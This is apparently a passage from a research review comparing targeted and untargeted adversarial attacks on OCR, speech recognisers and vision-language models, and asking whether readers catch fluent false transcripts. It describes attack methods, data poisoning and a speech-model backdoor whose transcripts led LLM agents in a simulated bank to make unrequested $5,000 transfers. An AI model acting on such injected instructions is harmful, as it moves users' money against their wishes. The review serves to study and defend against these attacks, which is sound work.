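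Write U for the set of all wrong outputs, M for the readable false ones and t' for the single chosen text. Each set contains the next:

U ⊃ M ⊃ {t'}

Let d(S) be the smallest change to the image that makes the recogniser output something in the set S. Any image that produces t' also produces a member of M and of U, so

d(U) ≤ d(M) ≤ d({t'})

This follows from the definitions and needs no experiment. It leaves open how large the gaps are, and either could be zero.

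Counting strings gives a rough idea of the gap between U and M. The line has 22 characters including spaces. If we ignore capitals and use only letters and spaces, each character can be replaced in 26 ways, which gives 572 errors that differ from the original in one place. Only about two of them would pass as a sensible sentence: "The load is due in May" and, with an abbreviated month, "The loan is due in Mar".

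Cheng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole sequences. A model that outputs sentences can produce an almost unlimited number of them, so the inputs that produce one particular sentence should make up a tiny fraction of the space the attacker searches. They add that a model may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

However, their own results show that counting strings can give the wrong answer. One attack on their translation model had to change the output word at every position. Nearly all possible word sequences meet that condition, yet the attack succeeded on only 89.4% of sentences and changed an average of 3.5 source words. Another attack had to make one chosen keyword appear anywhere in the translation. Very few word sequences contain any given keyword, yet this attack succeeded every time and changed an average of 1.8 source words. The inequality doesn't apply here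 because neither set of word sequences contains the other. A translation with one new word is probably closer to what the model would have written anyway than a translation with every word replaced.

The rarity of inputs that produce a chosen text is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who has the model's parameters. Random changes to a recording would practically never produce a chosen sentence, but an attacker can use gradients to find changes that make it more likely. Carlini and Wagner obtained their chosen transcript in every attempt on DeepSpeech. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) estimates that an attacker who alters the internal values of a Pythia language model must control between about 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output. One output token takes about 16 bits to specify, so it requires control of between 240 and 400 bits.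 A greyscale image of a million pixels, each of which may move up to 8 brightness steps either way, offers about 4 million bits. At the Pythia ratio, that would be enough for more than ten thousand tokens. The real number must be lower, because a recogniser discards much of the information in the pixels, and nobody has measured this ratio for OCR.

Image classifiers give the cleanest measurements of how much harder a chosen error is to produce than an arbitrary one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest. On a classifier with 1,000 labels, the untargeted attack needed an average distance of 0.32 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Producing a randomly chosen label needed 0.96, and producing the hardest of 100 sampled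 labels needed 2.22. All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the added difficulty appeared only as a larger, though still small, change to the image.

### The same images with and without a target

Few studies of recognisers run targeted and untargeted attacks under equal conditions. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) did so for image description in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. They attacked four vision-language models using 1,000 photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes and 50 optimisation steps in each case. The untargeted attack pushed the image encoder's output away from its output for the original photograph. The targeted attack pulled it towards the output for a randomly chosen second photograph. Another language model then judged whether the description had changed or, for targeted attacks, whether it matched the second photograph. The table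 gives the success rates in percent at the smallest limit they tried, about 13 brightness steps out of 255.

| Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 93.7 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15 | 99.79 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 93.0 |

The gap is very large, but the task was demanding. A typical pair might require the model to describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp, which is more like replacing a whole page than changing "increase" to "decrease". An untargeted success here can also be a fluent description of something that isn't in the photograph, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to choose the content than of how hard it is to make it readable.

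The attack method also explains some of the gap. When Zini and colleagues quadrupled the limit, targeted success on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2%, which suggests that the optimisation was stuck. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) used a more detailed objective that matches the two images at every position the language model receives. On a Qwen2.5-VL model, this attack succeeded on 33.0% of image pairs with changes of at most 4 brightness steps. The test was also stricter, since the model had to name the new object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there.

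The answers to those separate questions show why replacement is difficult. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, the attack made the model confirm the new object in 80.6% of pairs but fully replaced the original in only 38.2%. In the remaining cases where the new object appeared, the model usually reported a mixture. A different attack, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison, removed the original object more often than it introduced the new one. As they raised its limit from 4 to 16 brightness steps, the share of answers denying the original object rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model named the new object only about 0.5% of the time. An untargeted attacker only has to remove the original content, while one who wants "decrease" in place of "increase" must also produce the new word.

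Forcing a model to output a chosen sentence can be easy when the attacker has full access to the model and the question is fixed. *AdPO* (2025), which proposes a defence, reports 100% success against an unprotected LLaVA-1.5 model, also with changes of at most 4 brightness steps. It tested five target strings, including wrong medical diagnoses and fake news, on 20 images each, and counted an attack as successful if the string appeared anywhere in the output. Zhang and colleagues found that these attacks work much less well when the user asks a question the attacker did not prepare for. This weakness matters less in OCR, where the instruction is nearly always to transcribe the page.

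### Forged answers about invoices

*Counterfeit Answers* comes closer to document forgery. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues took 1,000 real invoices with five questions each and attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions directly from a page image. They had both models' parameters and knew the questions in advance. They allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps and ran 20 optimisation steps on Pix2Struct, compared with 32 and 100 on Donut. On Donut, the ordinary training loss stopped improving before the model produced the target answer, so they replaced it with one that ignores any token the model already outputs correctly, much like the improved loss in the DeepSpeech attack.

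The attackers succeeded in changing one answer nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut, while the answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same. They also tried changes of up to 96 steps confined to a small square in the bottom right corner of the page, where the perturbation could pass for a stamp or logo. This still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

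Success fell as the attackers tried to control more answers on the same invoice, partly because an attempt counted as a success only if every targeted answer matched exactly. The decline was gradual on Pix2Struct, but on Donut success was already close to zero with two answers. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of matching, both would match 64% of the time, so the counting rule alone cannot explain Donut's drop. Either the second target phrase was much harder than the first, or the changes needed for one answer interfered with those needed for the other. Many of the failed answers still resembled the target.

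The choice of targets limits what we can infer about forgery from these rates. The attackers used a fixed list: "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". The single-answer results all appear to use only "No Answer". Making a model output that phrase on 1,000 different invoices takes real control, but a clerk or payment program that receives it instead of a total will probably check the invoice. An attacker after money would want a believable false amount. The researchers say their method extends to any string, including amounts, but they didn't test one. A false total might be easier to produce, because the model would already tend to output a number there, or harder, because every digit has to be right.

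The untargeted experiments can't show how much harder the targeted goal was, because the researchers gave the untargeted attack one optimisation step and the targeted attack 20 or 100. One step was enough for a high success rate on single questions, which fits the argument that arbitrary errors are easier to produce, but the rate fell when every answer on the invoice had to be wrong. Requiring several failures at once shrinks the set of acceptable outputs, as requiring several chosen answers does. The attack also did little damage to questions the attackers had not included, and confining it to the corner square made little difference.

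The baseline is also a problem. On unaltered invoices, Pix2Struct scored 51.27% and Donut 41.14% on a measure that gives full credit for exact answers and partial credit for close ones, so at least 48% of Pix2Struct's clean answers and 58% of Donut's differed from the correct text. The paper counts any answer that differs from the correct one as an untargeted success, so these answers would count even without an attack. It defines damage to the other answers in a similar way, which is hard to reconcile with the low damage it reports. Perhaps the researchers compared the altered answers with the models' clean ones instead.

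### The attempt on DeepSeek-OCR

Sun and colleagues set themselves a much harder task, since they could see only the text that DeepSeek-OCR returned. They measured the similarity of two texts a and b as

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the number of characters in matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 1. An untargeted attack succeeded if the new transcript scored 0.05 or less against the original one. None of the nine completed pages reached that score. In the targeted runs, the attack never produced the requested text.

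Even the demonstration page that sent the model into a loop, which was outside the formal trial, would have failed the test, because its similarity score was 0.0571. The result of zero out of nine therefore means only that none of the pages was almost completely destroyed, and some of the transcripts could still contain serious errors.

Nine pages are also too few to estimate a success rate. If the attack worked on 28% of pages, it would still fail on nine in a row about one time in twenty. Sun and colleagues had not yet transcribed the same clean page repeatedly to see how much the output varies between runs, or finished the comparisons with random noise, blur and compression. Without those tests, nobody can tell whether the computed pattern caused the loop or the model would have looped on any slightly damaged copy of that page.

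The trial illustrates why a chosen text is difficult to reach without the model's parameters. The attackers estimated the effect of each change by trying four random patterns per round for 20 rounds, or 80 patterns in total, on an image with millions of pixel values. A white-box attacker can calculate the effect of every pixel in each round. Patterns that leave the transcript unchanged are also useless, because the score stays the same and the attackers can't tell which direction would improve it. This is a particular problem for small edits. If the chosen text differs from a 1,000-character page in two characters, the clean transcript already scores 0.998 against the target, and the score can't improve until one of those two characters changes. For targeted runs, Sun and colleagues required the remaining difference to shrink to 5% of its starting value, which in this example means a perfect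 match.

Other black-box attacks on OCR have needed far more noise to cause even arbitrary errors. Salaun and colleagues tested two on lines of text. The more effective one raised the word error rate above 70% on GOT-OCR2, Tesseract and EasyOCR (another open-source program), but only with changes of up to 64 brightness steps, eight times the main limit in the DeepSeek-OCR trial. At 8 steps, Tesseract and EasyOCR misread only about 4% to 6% of characters in the altered lines.

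### Every word has to be right

To produce an exact target text, an attacker must control the whole output, including the parts that should stay the same. If a recogniser returns each word of the chosen text with 99% probability, and errors are independent, it returns a 20-word sentence perfectly 82% of the time but a 161-word page, the length of the altered NATO email, only 20% of the time. In practice, errors are not independent. In a generative recogniser, one wrong word affects the prediction of every later word, although a correct beginning makes the rest of a natural sentence more likely.

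*Attention Hijacking* (2026) tested how the length of the target text affects success by making the vision-language model InternVL-2.5 output strings of random words. When the attacker had access to the model's parameters, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for targets of up to 60 words, provided the user asked exactly the question it was built for. Success declined for longer targets. Random words are hard to produce because the model cannot use its knowledge of language to complete them. Altering one word on a page is easier, since the model would produce nearly all of that text without any attack.

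Exact matching can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), the researchers played an altered recording through a portable speaker ten times and recorded it with a laptop microphone. The transcript matched the target exactly in only four of the ten recordings, but on average 9% of its words were wrong. If a planted sentence says that a payment has arrived, a misspelled "the" would make it fail an exact match but wouldn't change what the reader understands.

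### Context, compression and other models

The recogniser's use of neighbouring text makes precise edits harder, which is why Song and Shmatikov needed a new perturbation for every word. Models that read whole pages use more context. When Salaun and colleagues gave GOT-OCR2 isolated lines with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, it misread about 19% of characters, but its character error rate on full pages stayed near zero. They conclude that the surrounding page helps the model compensate for local noise. But GOT-OCR2 was trained on full pages, which may make it unusually poor at reading isolated lines, and errors in one line add little to a whole page's error rate. If the surrounding page does help, an attacker who wants to change one date must overcome evidence from the rest of the page, unless the page fits both dates equally well.

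Compression and resizing make small, unplanned changes to the perturbation. These changes do little harm to an attack when nearly every nearby output counts as a success, but when only one string counts, almost any change to the output makes the attack fail. This would explain Chen and Xu's result with the median filter.

An attacker who knows the processing steps can plan for them. Pix2Struct and Donut resize each page before reading it, so *Counterfeit Answers* rebuilt those steps in a form that allowed gradients to be computed through the resizing. It also rounded the pixels to whole brightness values after every optimisation step and tested the saved files on unmodified copies of the models. An attacker would lose this advantage against a commercial service that resizes pages in an unknown way. Zhang and colleagues left out compression and rescaling, and say that their limits measure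 what substitution alone requires, not what a deployable attack would require.

Transfer to another model is a similar but larger disturbance. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) tested it with versions of DeepSpeech trained on the same data with the same settings. The researchers altered 98 recordings to produce commands such as "open the door" on one version, then tested the results on the others. None of 17,243 altered recordings produced the command on another version, and neither did any of 239,968 made with a second method. The command was not among the ten most likely transcripts either. The commands also failed to transfer between versions that started from the same random seed, because small variations in the computation during training still made the versions different.

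Untargeted attacks can transfer between models far better than targeted ones. The perturbations that Nafez and colleagues computed on public speech recognisers also badly disrupted privately trained versions. But this isn't a fair comparison with the 2020 study, because the private versions were derived directly from the attacked models, whereas the 2020 researchers trained each version of DeepSpeech from scratch. Untargeted noise doesn't always transfer, as Xie and colleagues found when they tried noise made for CTC recognisers on Whisper.

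Targeted attacks can sometimes transfer to other models. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that gradient-based attacks on speech can transfer, contradicting earlier work. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) shows that success with images depends heavily on the method. With only the simplest part of the attack's objective, 67.7% of the images fooled LLaVA in some way, but only 27.6% produced the intended description. With the full objective, the figures were 99.6% and 96.4%. These image attacks aimed for a description with the right general content, so their success doesn't show that an exact sentence or sum of money would transfer equally well.

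### Choosing the easiest of many decisive words

The argument so far assumes that the attacker must produce one particular text, but a real attacker may have several to choose from. A contract contains many dates, amounts and negations, and changing any one of them might be enough. If there were 20 useful changes and each had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 88% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since several changes to the same page may fail on a given model for the same reason, but the attacker still gains from having more options.

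The choice of target makes a large difference in several experiments. *The Faults in our ASRs* replaced the target "open the door" with DeepSpeech's second most likely transcript, and 6.5% of the faint perturbations and 40% of the strong ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, 3.0% and 31% transferred. Ebrahimi and colleagues succeeded far more often when they targeted a translation model's second choice than its hundredth. The effect can be small when the attack is already strong. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attack made an image classifier return its second most likely label in every test, after an average of 1.02 queries, and its least likely label in 97% of tests, after an average of 2.20.

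The false text that is easiest to produce may be useless to the attacker. *The Faults in our ASRs* gives the example of "Mary had a little lamb", for which the second most likely transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb". That is grammatical and false, but nobody gains from it. Few of the readable changes to a document are useful to an attacker, and the model's second choice will often be a misspelling or a missing comma.

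Numbers are the most important exception. Of the 36 ways to change one digit of "4180", 35 give an ordinary four-digit amount, and the other starts with a zero. In the sentence about the loan, only about two of 572 single-character changes made sense. An attack that aimed only to make the recogniser misread a digit would therefore usually produce a believable amount. The attacker might still care whether the amount goes up or down, which rules out roughly half of the changes. Writing the amount twice, as on a cheque, removes most of the attacker's advantage because both readings must agree.

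This objection is strong when the attacker has the model's parameters. The attacker can then find false readings to which the model already assigns high probability, pick a harmful one and compute the image for it. Producing some useful falsehood may then be only slightly harder than producing an arbitrary error. Producing a falsehood chosen in advance remains harder on average, although the attacks on DeepSpeech and Tesseract show that it can be quite feasible.

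The objection is weaker when the attacker sees only the final text, which doesn't show the model's second choice. Sun and colleagues selected Chinese pages for their targeted runs because changing a few characters there can change a field's meaning. An attacker looking for an easy target would try small edits like these, but DeepSeek-OCR's output stayed exactly the same.

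## What readers and automated systems do with readable false text

A planted falsehood helps an attacker only if the recipient believes it or acts on it. Clerks, doctors and programs often use a recogniser's text without checking the original page or recording, so they can assess only the text itself.

### What the words alone reveal

Readers recognise gibberish when they see strings that aren't words, sentences that don't parse or phrases that repeat for no reason. They also catch some fluent errors because the subject doesn't fit the context. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) gives examples from a clinic that uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun.

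The same program wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. The line is grammatical and medically sensible, and it would have looked normal in an oncologist's notes. The cardiologists caught the error because chemotherapy is outside their field, and presumably because they had just spoken to the patient.

A reader who has only the text can weigh the evidence like this:

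odds(wrong | text) = odds(wrong) × p(text | wrong) / p(text | right)

Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a misread word or date. A string like "hxrqe" almost never appears on a correctly read page, so a reader who sees it concludes that something went wrong. The dinner date "Thursday, May 21", which Tesseract returned for the altered invitation to Hillary Clinton, could appear on a correct page about as easily as on a tampered one. Seeing it therefore leaves the odds of an error at about one in 1,000, however carefully the reader studies the sentence.

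In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between errors that a reader can repair and errors that a reader can't. Most people who read "orchestra violence" will work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". When a recogniser invents a whole sentence, the reader may have no original words to reconstruct. Koenecke and colleagues argue that such a sentence can permanently change a reader's impression of the speaker.

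### How often people notice errors

Experiments on noticing errors have used ordinary mistakes, and people miss a large share of them. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had 48 people record 1,920 short sentences. A synthetic voice then read Google's transcript of each sentence aloud once. In one example, the recogniser transcribed "I do recommend your book" as "I really do command your book group".

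At normal playback speed, participants judged correctly 80% of the time whether the result contained any error. They had more trouble locating the errors, finding 49% of them across all playback conditions (62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and only 2% of added words). Even so, 94% agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. Nowrin and Vertanen cite an earlier experiment in which sighted people missed about half of the errors at normal speed, and another in which blind people identified 42% of errors and sighted people 38%.

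These figures don't transfer directly to someone reading a transcript. Reading is easier than listening once to a synthetic voice, but the participants knew the correct sentence because they had just said it, and a clerk reading someone else's words doesn't have that knowledge. The 2% figure is worrying because invented sentences are made up of added words, although a whole extra sentence should be easier to notice than a stray "really".

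*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted the errors at three stages in notes that doctors dictated in their ordinary work.

| | Recogniser's draft | After a transcriptionist's corrections | After the doctor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 83 office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |

Transcriptionists, who normally correct a draft against the recording, removed about 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. The doctors then removed 59% of the remaining errors in the office notes but only 16% in the discharge summaries. By the time the doctors had signed the summaries, medication errors had fallen from 14 to 6, but errors about diagnoses, procedures, symptoms, laboratory tests, examinations and scans still totaled 36.

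The comparison is unfair to the doctors in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easy errors. The counts also can't show whether the doctors read the summaries closely or just signed them. Still, the large improvement came from the transcriptionists, who could normally check the words against the audio. *For the record* (2026), a review of speech technology in healthcare, also credits human review with a large reduction in clinically significant errors.

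That review adds that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. But in Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment, people located missing words more often than any other type of error. The two findings are compatible because a missing word is conspicuous only to someone who knows what the speaker said.

The best evidence on fluent false text comes from messages written by a language model, not from transcripts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 physicians 18 AI-written draft replies to patients, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately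 with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Four faulty drafts are a small sample, but the readers were trained and were checking text in their own field.

There is less evidence on notes from AI scribes. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, note that hospitals rely on physicians to catch errors before a draft enters the record, while published evaluations mostly measure time saved and workload. They found no study of whether trainee doctors catch errors in these notes. They expect fluent drafts to encourage quick acceptance, since reviewing takes less effort than writing and people tend to trust automated output too much. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) adds that clinicians often lack the time and training to fact-check.

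Unlike people reading a record, people watching captioned video can usually hear the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people one-minute clips of talks with the sound on. Each person watched one clip with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles from Google Meet, which had an average word error rate of 31% in the researchers' tests. With the faulty subtitles, the speaker's average rating fell from 3.98 to 3.48 out of 5 for an Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for an American one. Ratings of the talk's content also fell.

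The viewers thus held the software's errors against the speaker even though they could hear the real words. But Kadoma and colleagues asked viewers only for their opinions of the subtitles, the speaker and the talk. They did not test whether viewers could find the errors or believed something false afterwards. A subtitle that changed "we accept" to "we reject" might hurt the speaker's clarity rating less and the viewer's understanding more.

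No study has tested how often readers notice changes of meaning caused by adversarial attacks in transcripts, captions or scanned records. Song and Shmatikov did not test readers, and in the listening tests for attacks on speech, people judged the audio, not the transcript. These changes could be harder to notice than ordinary errors, because an attacker can choose a word that fits. They could also be easier to notice if the new word contradicts something elsewhere in the text, as it did in the NATO email. An experiment would need readers who don't know the source, and a mixture of genuine and altered documents.

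### Whisper's invented sentences

Koenecke and colleagues provided the first large independent evidence of how often Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, writes fluent text that nobody spoke. They ran it in April and again in May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. They then looked for passages that differed between runs and made the transcript longer than the speech. When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence in April about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and one in May about dipping sticks in egg wash.

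A manual check confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses any invention that was identical in both transcriptions. The confirmed rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Recordings with longer silences tended to have more inventions, so transcripts of people who pause a lot are more likely to contain sentences they never said.

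The researchers judged 38% of the 312 affected transcripts to be potentially harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, false names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13%, and phrases such as "thanks for watching" or invented web addresses appeared in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one case, the speaker was unsure whether a boy in a story would take an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings.

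These percentages are the researchers' own assessment of what the text could do, not a measurement of what readers believed. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, states that reviewers can recognise and filter out most of them in transcripts of speech. Some of Koenecke and colleagues' examples support this. Few people would trust a reference to SnowBibbleDog.com in a retelling of *Cinderella*. But in another recording, the speaker described a girl who called her father to rescue a cat, and Whisper added "That's my daughter," which a reviewer without the audio would have no reason to delete.

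By December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or RevAI, and concluded that the problem was at that time specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test for most of those services, because the researchers gave them only recordings on which Whisper had already failed. The test would have missed any service that invents text only on other recordings.

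Later work contradicts the conclusion, at least for recordings without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four recognisers from other developers on noise, where the correct output is no text, and they produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files. Whisper still has the problem too. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.88% for Whisper-large-v3 on their collection of non-speech recordings. They reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activations. These rates are not comparable with the 1.4%, which comes from recordings of people talking.

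### Text that only a program reads

When a program is the only reader, an attacker can drop the requirement that the text make sense. Song and Shmatikov tested this with text classifiers. They knew the parameters of both Tesseract and the classifiers. Let h(t) be a classifier's score for the correct category of text t. For each word w, their algorithm tries every vocabulary word w' within two single-letter edits and computes

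Δ = h(t with w' in place of w) − h(t)

For each word, the attack keeps the replacement that lowers the score most. It then ranks the words by the size of that drop and makes the replacements in that order until the classifier fails. The method is greedy because it evaluates each word separately and never goes back to find a better combination.

One of their targets was a logistic regression model that judges whether short film reviews are favourable. It ignores word order and, in effect, adds up a weight for each word:

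log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = b + Σ v(w)

Here b is a constant and v(w) is the weight of word w. Replacing "best" with "mess" changes the total by v(mess) − v(best), regardless of the word's position or context. This explains the broken English in the altered review of "On Guard!", where "the" and "of" became "too". A person sees a typing error, but the model presumably gave "too" a negative weight because hostile reviewers often call films too long or too slow.

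Song and Shmatikov had to replace an average of 30% of the words in these short reviews to bring the score for the correct category below 0.1. For a neural network that judged longer reviews from the film site IMDB, replacing only 1% to 2% of the words pushed that score below 0.01. A longer review with so few changes would still be mostly readable, so a quick look at the extracted text might not reveal the attack.

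They then selected 250 altered reviews from each collection and computed images to make Tesseract return the altered text. On Tesseract's output, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%, and the IMDB classifier's fell from 100% to 0%. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers used only reviews that the classifiers had judged correctly at first and misjudged after the words were replaced. On ordinary test reviews, the classifiers were right 78.4% and 90.1% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that attacks which work on plain text nearly always still work after OCR, but it doesn't show that any review could be altered to fool the classifier.

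Tesseract returned the intended text for the IMDB reviews only 88.7% of the time, but every review fooled the classifier. The output didn't have to match the intended text exactly, because the attacker only needed a low score.

Near misses seem to have been less useful when the attacker wanted a specific category. Song and Shmatikov trained another classifier to sort newsgroup posts into atheism, religion, graphics and space, then tried to move posts from each topic to the other three. As plain text, 97.5% to 100% of the posts moved to the chosen topic, depending on the pair. The changes affected about 5% to 34% of the words, and moving posts from religion to space took the most. In a test on 250 images, Tesseract returned the intended text 84.8% of the time, and the classifier assigned the chosen topic to 86.3%. If both figures cover all 250 images, hardly any of the misread posts reached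 the chosen topic.

The classifiers were simple by current standards. A large language model doing the same job might recognise that "too mess too the Swashbucklers" isn't English, but these experiments can't show whether it would then reject the text, guess at the original or score it anyway. An attacker may not need odd wording, because a payment program that takes a total from an invoice-reading model will accept any number in the right format.

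Altered text can also harm a classifier during training if its developers use OCR to collect the training data. In Song and Shmatikov's poisoning test, the attacker changes the words of some training reviews to suggest the wrong opinion but leaves the labels unchanged. A model trained on a review that is labelled "favourable" but uses hostile vocabulary learns some associations backwards. Song and Shmatikov retrained the film-review model with different shares of altered reviews and report that its accuracy on test data fell.

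A person who checked the extracted text would notice the altered training reviews, because the attack replaced 87% of their words on average. But someone who checked the images would see normal reviews with correct labels. Song and Shmatikov retrained the model directly on the altered text and separately tested images of 300 reviews, for which Tesseract returned the intended text 91.3% of the time. They did not test the full process from image to retrained model.

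### AI scribes and agents

An AI scribe has more knowledge of language than those classifiers, but it can still pass on a plausible false statement. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into the medical note, and the other carried 12.

Whose words the interpreter misreported mattered more than which brand of scribe was used. The two scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in the clinician's. This is probably because the clinician spoke the language of the note, so the scribes could use the clinician's own words, whereas they relied on the interpreter's version of the patient's. The exact rates are uncertain with only ten errors in each group, but human readers also do better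 when they know the original words.

An AI agent can act on a false transcript using tools such as a banking interface. The clearest evidence comes from Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*. They further trained a speech model to produce false text when it hears one particular person and to transcribe everyone else normally, a hidden rule called a backdoor. Because they altered the model rather than the recording, the study can't show how easily perturbing a recording could produce the same transcripts, but it does show what can happen once an agent receives them.

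When the backdoor targeted the actor Judi Dench on Whisper-medium, it replaced her words with "I am hacked" in 90.2% of clips. A backdoor that reversed her meaning by adding or removing a negation worked in only 35.0% of the clips where such an edit was possible. Krčo and colleagues explain that a fixed phrase is always the same, while the position of a negation depends on what the speaker says. Even the 35.0% is lenient in one respect, because it ignores errors outside the words that the attack meant to change.

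The negation backdoor also made the model worse at transcribing other people. On one standard collection of recordings, its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7%. With the backdoor that wrote "I am hacked", the rate was 13.2%. A user might notice the decline before noticing any reversed sentence.

In a third experiment, the altered model kept the speaker's words and added an instruction to transfer $5,000. Krčo and colleagues gave the transcripts to four agents in a simulated bank. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that contained the instruction and, of those, the percentage for which each agent made the transfer.

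| Altered speech model | Instruction in transcript | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 47.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 94.8 | 70.8 | 48.9 | 76.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents carried out the instruction in up to 87.5% of cases, but the highest average in its detailed results is 94.8%. Both figures cover only transcripts that contained the instruction. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages suggests that about 77% of all the target's clips would lead to a transfer for Whisper-medium with Claude Opus, and about 73% for Qwen2.5-Omni with GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because each average is based on at most 32 transcripts from each of three training runs, and GPT-4o's results with Whisper-medium varied widely between runs.

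The agents received the transcript as the user's own request and had no recording to compare it with. A human assistant might have wondered why an ordinary remark ended with an order to move money, and in many cases the agents did not make the transfer. A changed amount or payee in a payment the user had requested would look less suspicious. Krčo and colleagues did not test the agents on such changes or on reversed negations.

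### Visible failures and accepted records

"I am hacked" is an alarming transcript, but the person who sees it will probably repeat the sentence or report a fault. The cost of an error depends heavily on whether somebody notices it in time. If q is the probability that they do, r the cost of redoing the work and f the cost of acting on false text, the expected cost is

q · r + (1 − q) · f

Suppose it costs $5 to retype an invoice and $1,000 to pay the wrong amount, and that every error the staff miss leads to a wrong payment. If they notice garbled text 99% of the time, the expected cost is about $15 per error. If they notice a fluent error one time in three, as the physicians did with faulty drafts, the expected cost is about $668. These amounts are invented, but the gap stays large whenever acting on the false text costs far more than repeating the work.

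Some visible failures also do harm. A garbled emergency call can delay an ambulance, and a deaf viewer can't ask for a live caption to be repeated. A fluent error in a detail that nobody uses, on the other hand, may do no harm. In medicine, though, the details at risk are often important, and a sentence with the wrong dose or the wrong knee usually reads as well as the correct one. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of the research on clinical notes, finds that recognisers still make significant errors in drug names, measurements, negations, and left and right.

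Staff can also spot garbled text and know which documents to check. To catch fluent errors, they would have to check every document. In the simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written draft. An organisation that adopted the software to save time has a reason to shorten this editing.

Later readers are likely to trust a false record more once someone has approved it. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that no established standards exist for keeping an audit trail of how software generated a clinical note. A doctor who reads "continue chemotherapy" a year later may have no recording to check it against.

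## Measuring a change of meaning

The harm a false transcript does depends on which words are wrong, but the figure researchers report most often shows only how many are wrong. Several groups have proposed measures that come closer to measuring a change of meaning. All of those below compare the output with a correct transcript, so they suit experiments, where researchers have one, but not a clerk who has only the output.

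### Counting wrong words

Word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A program first lines up the two texts in whichever way needs the fewest changes.

WER can give a better score to a transcript that reverses a speaker's meaning than to one that preserves it. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) criticises the measure using the example of a patient who says "There is some extra bleeding". If the recogniser writes "there isn't some extra bleeding", it has replaced one word out of five, and the WER is 20%. If it writes "there's some extra bleeding", it has replaced "there" and dropped "is", so the WER is 40% even though the meaning is unchanged.

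A perfect attack that swaps k words in a text of N words produces a WER of k/N, which is why the altered NATO email scored 1.2%. The WER is lower when the attacker changes fewer words or the document is longer.

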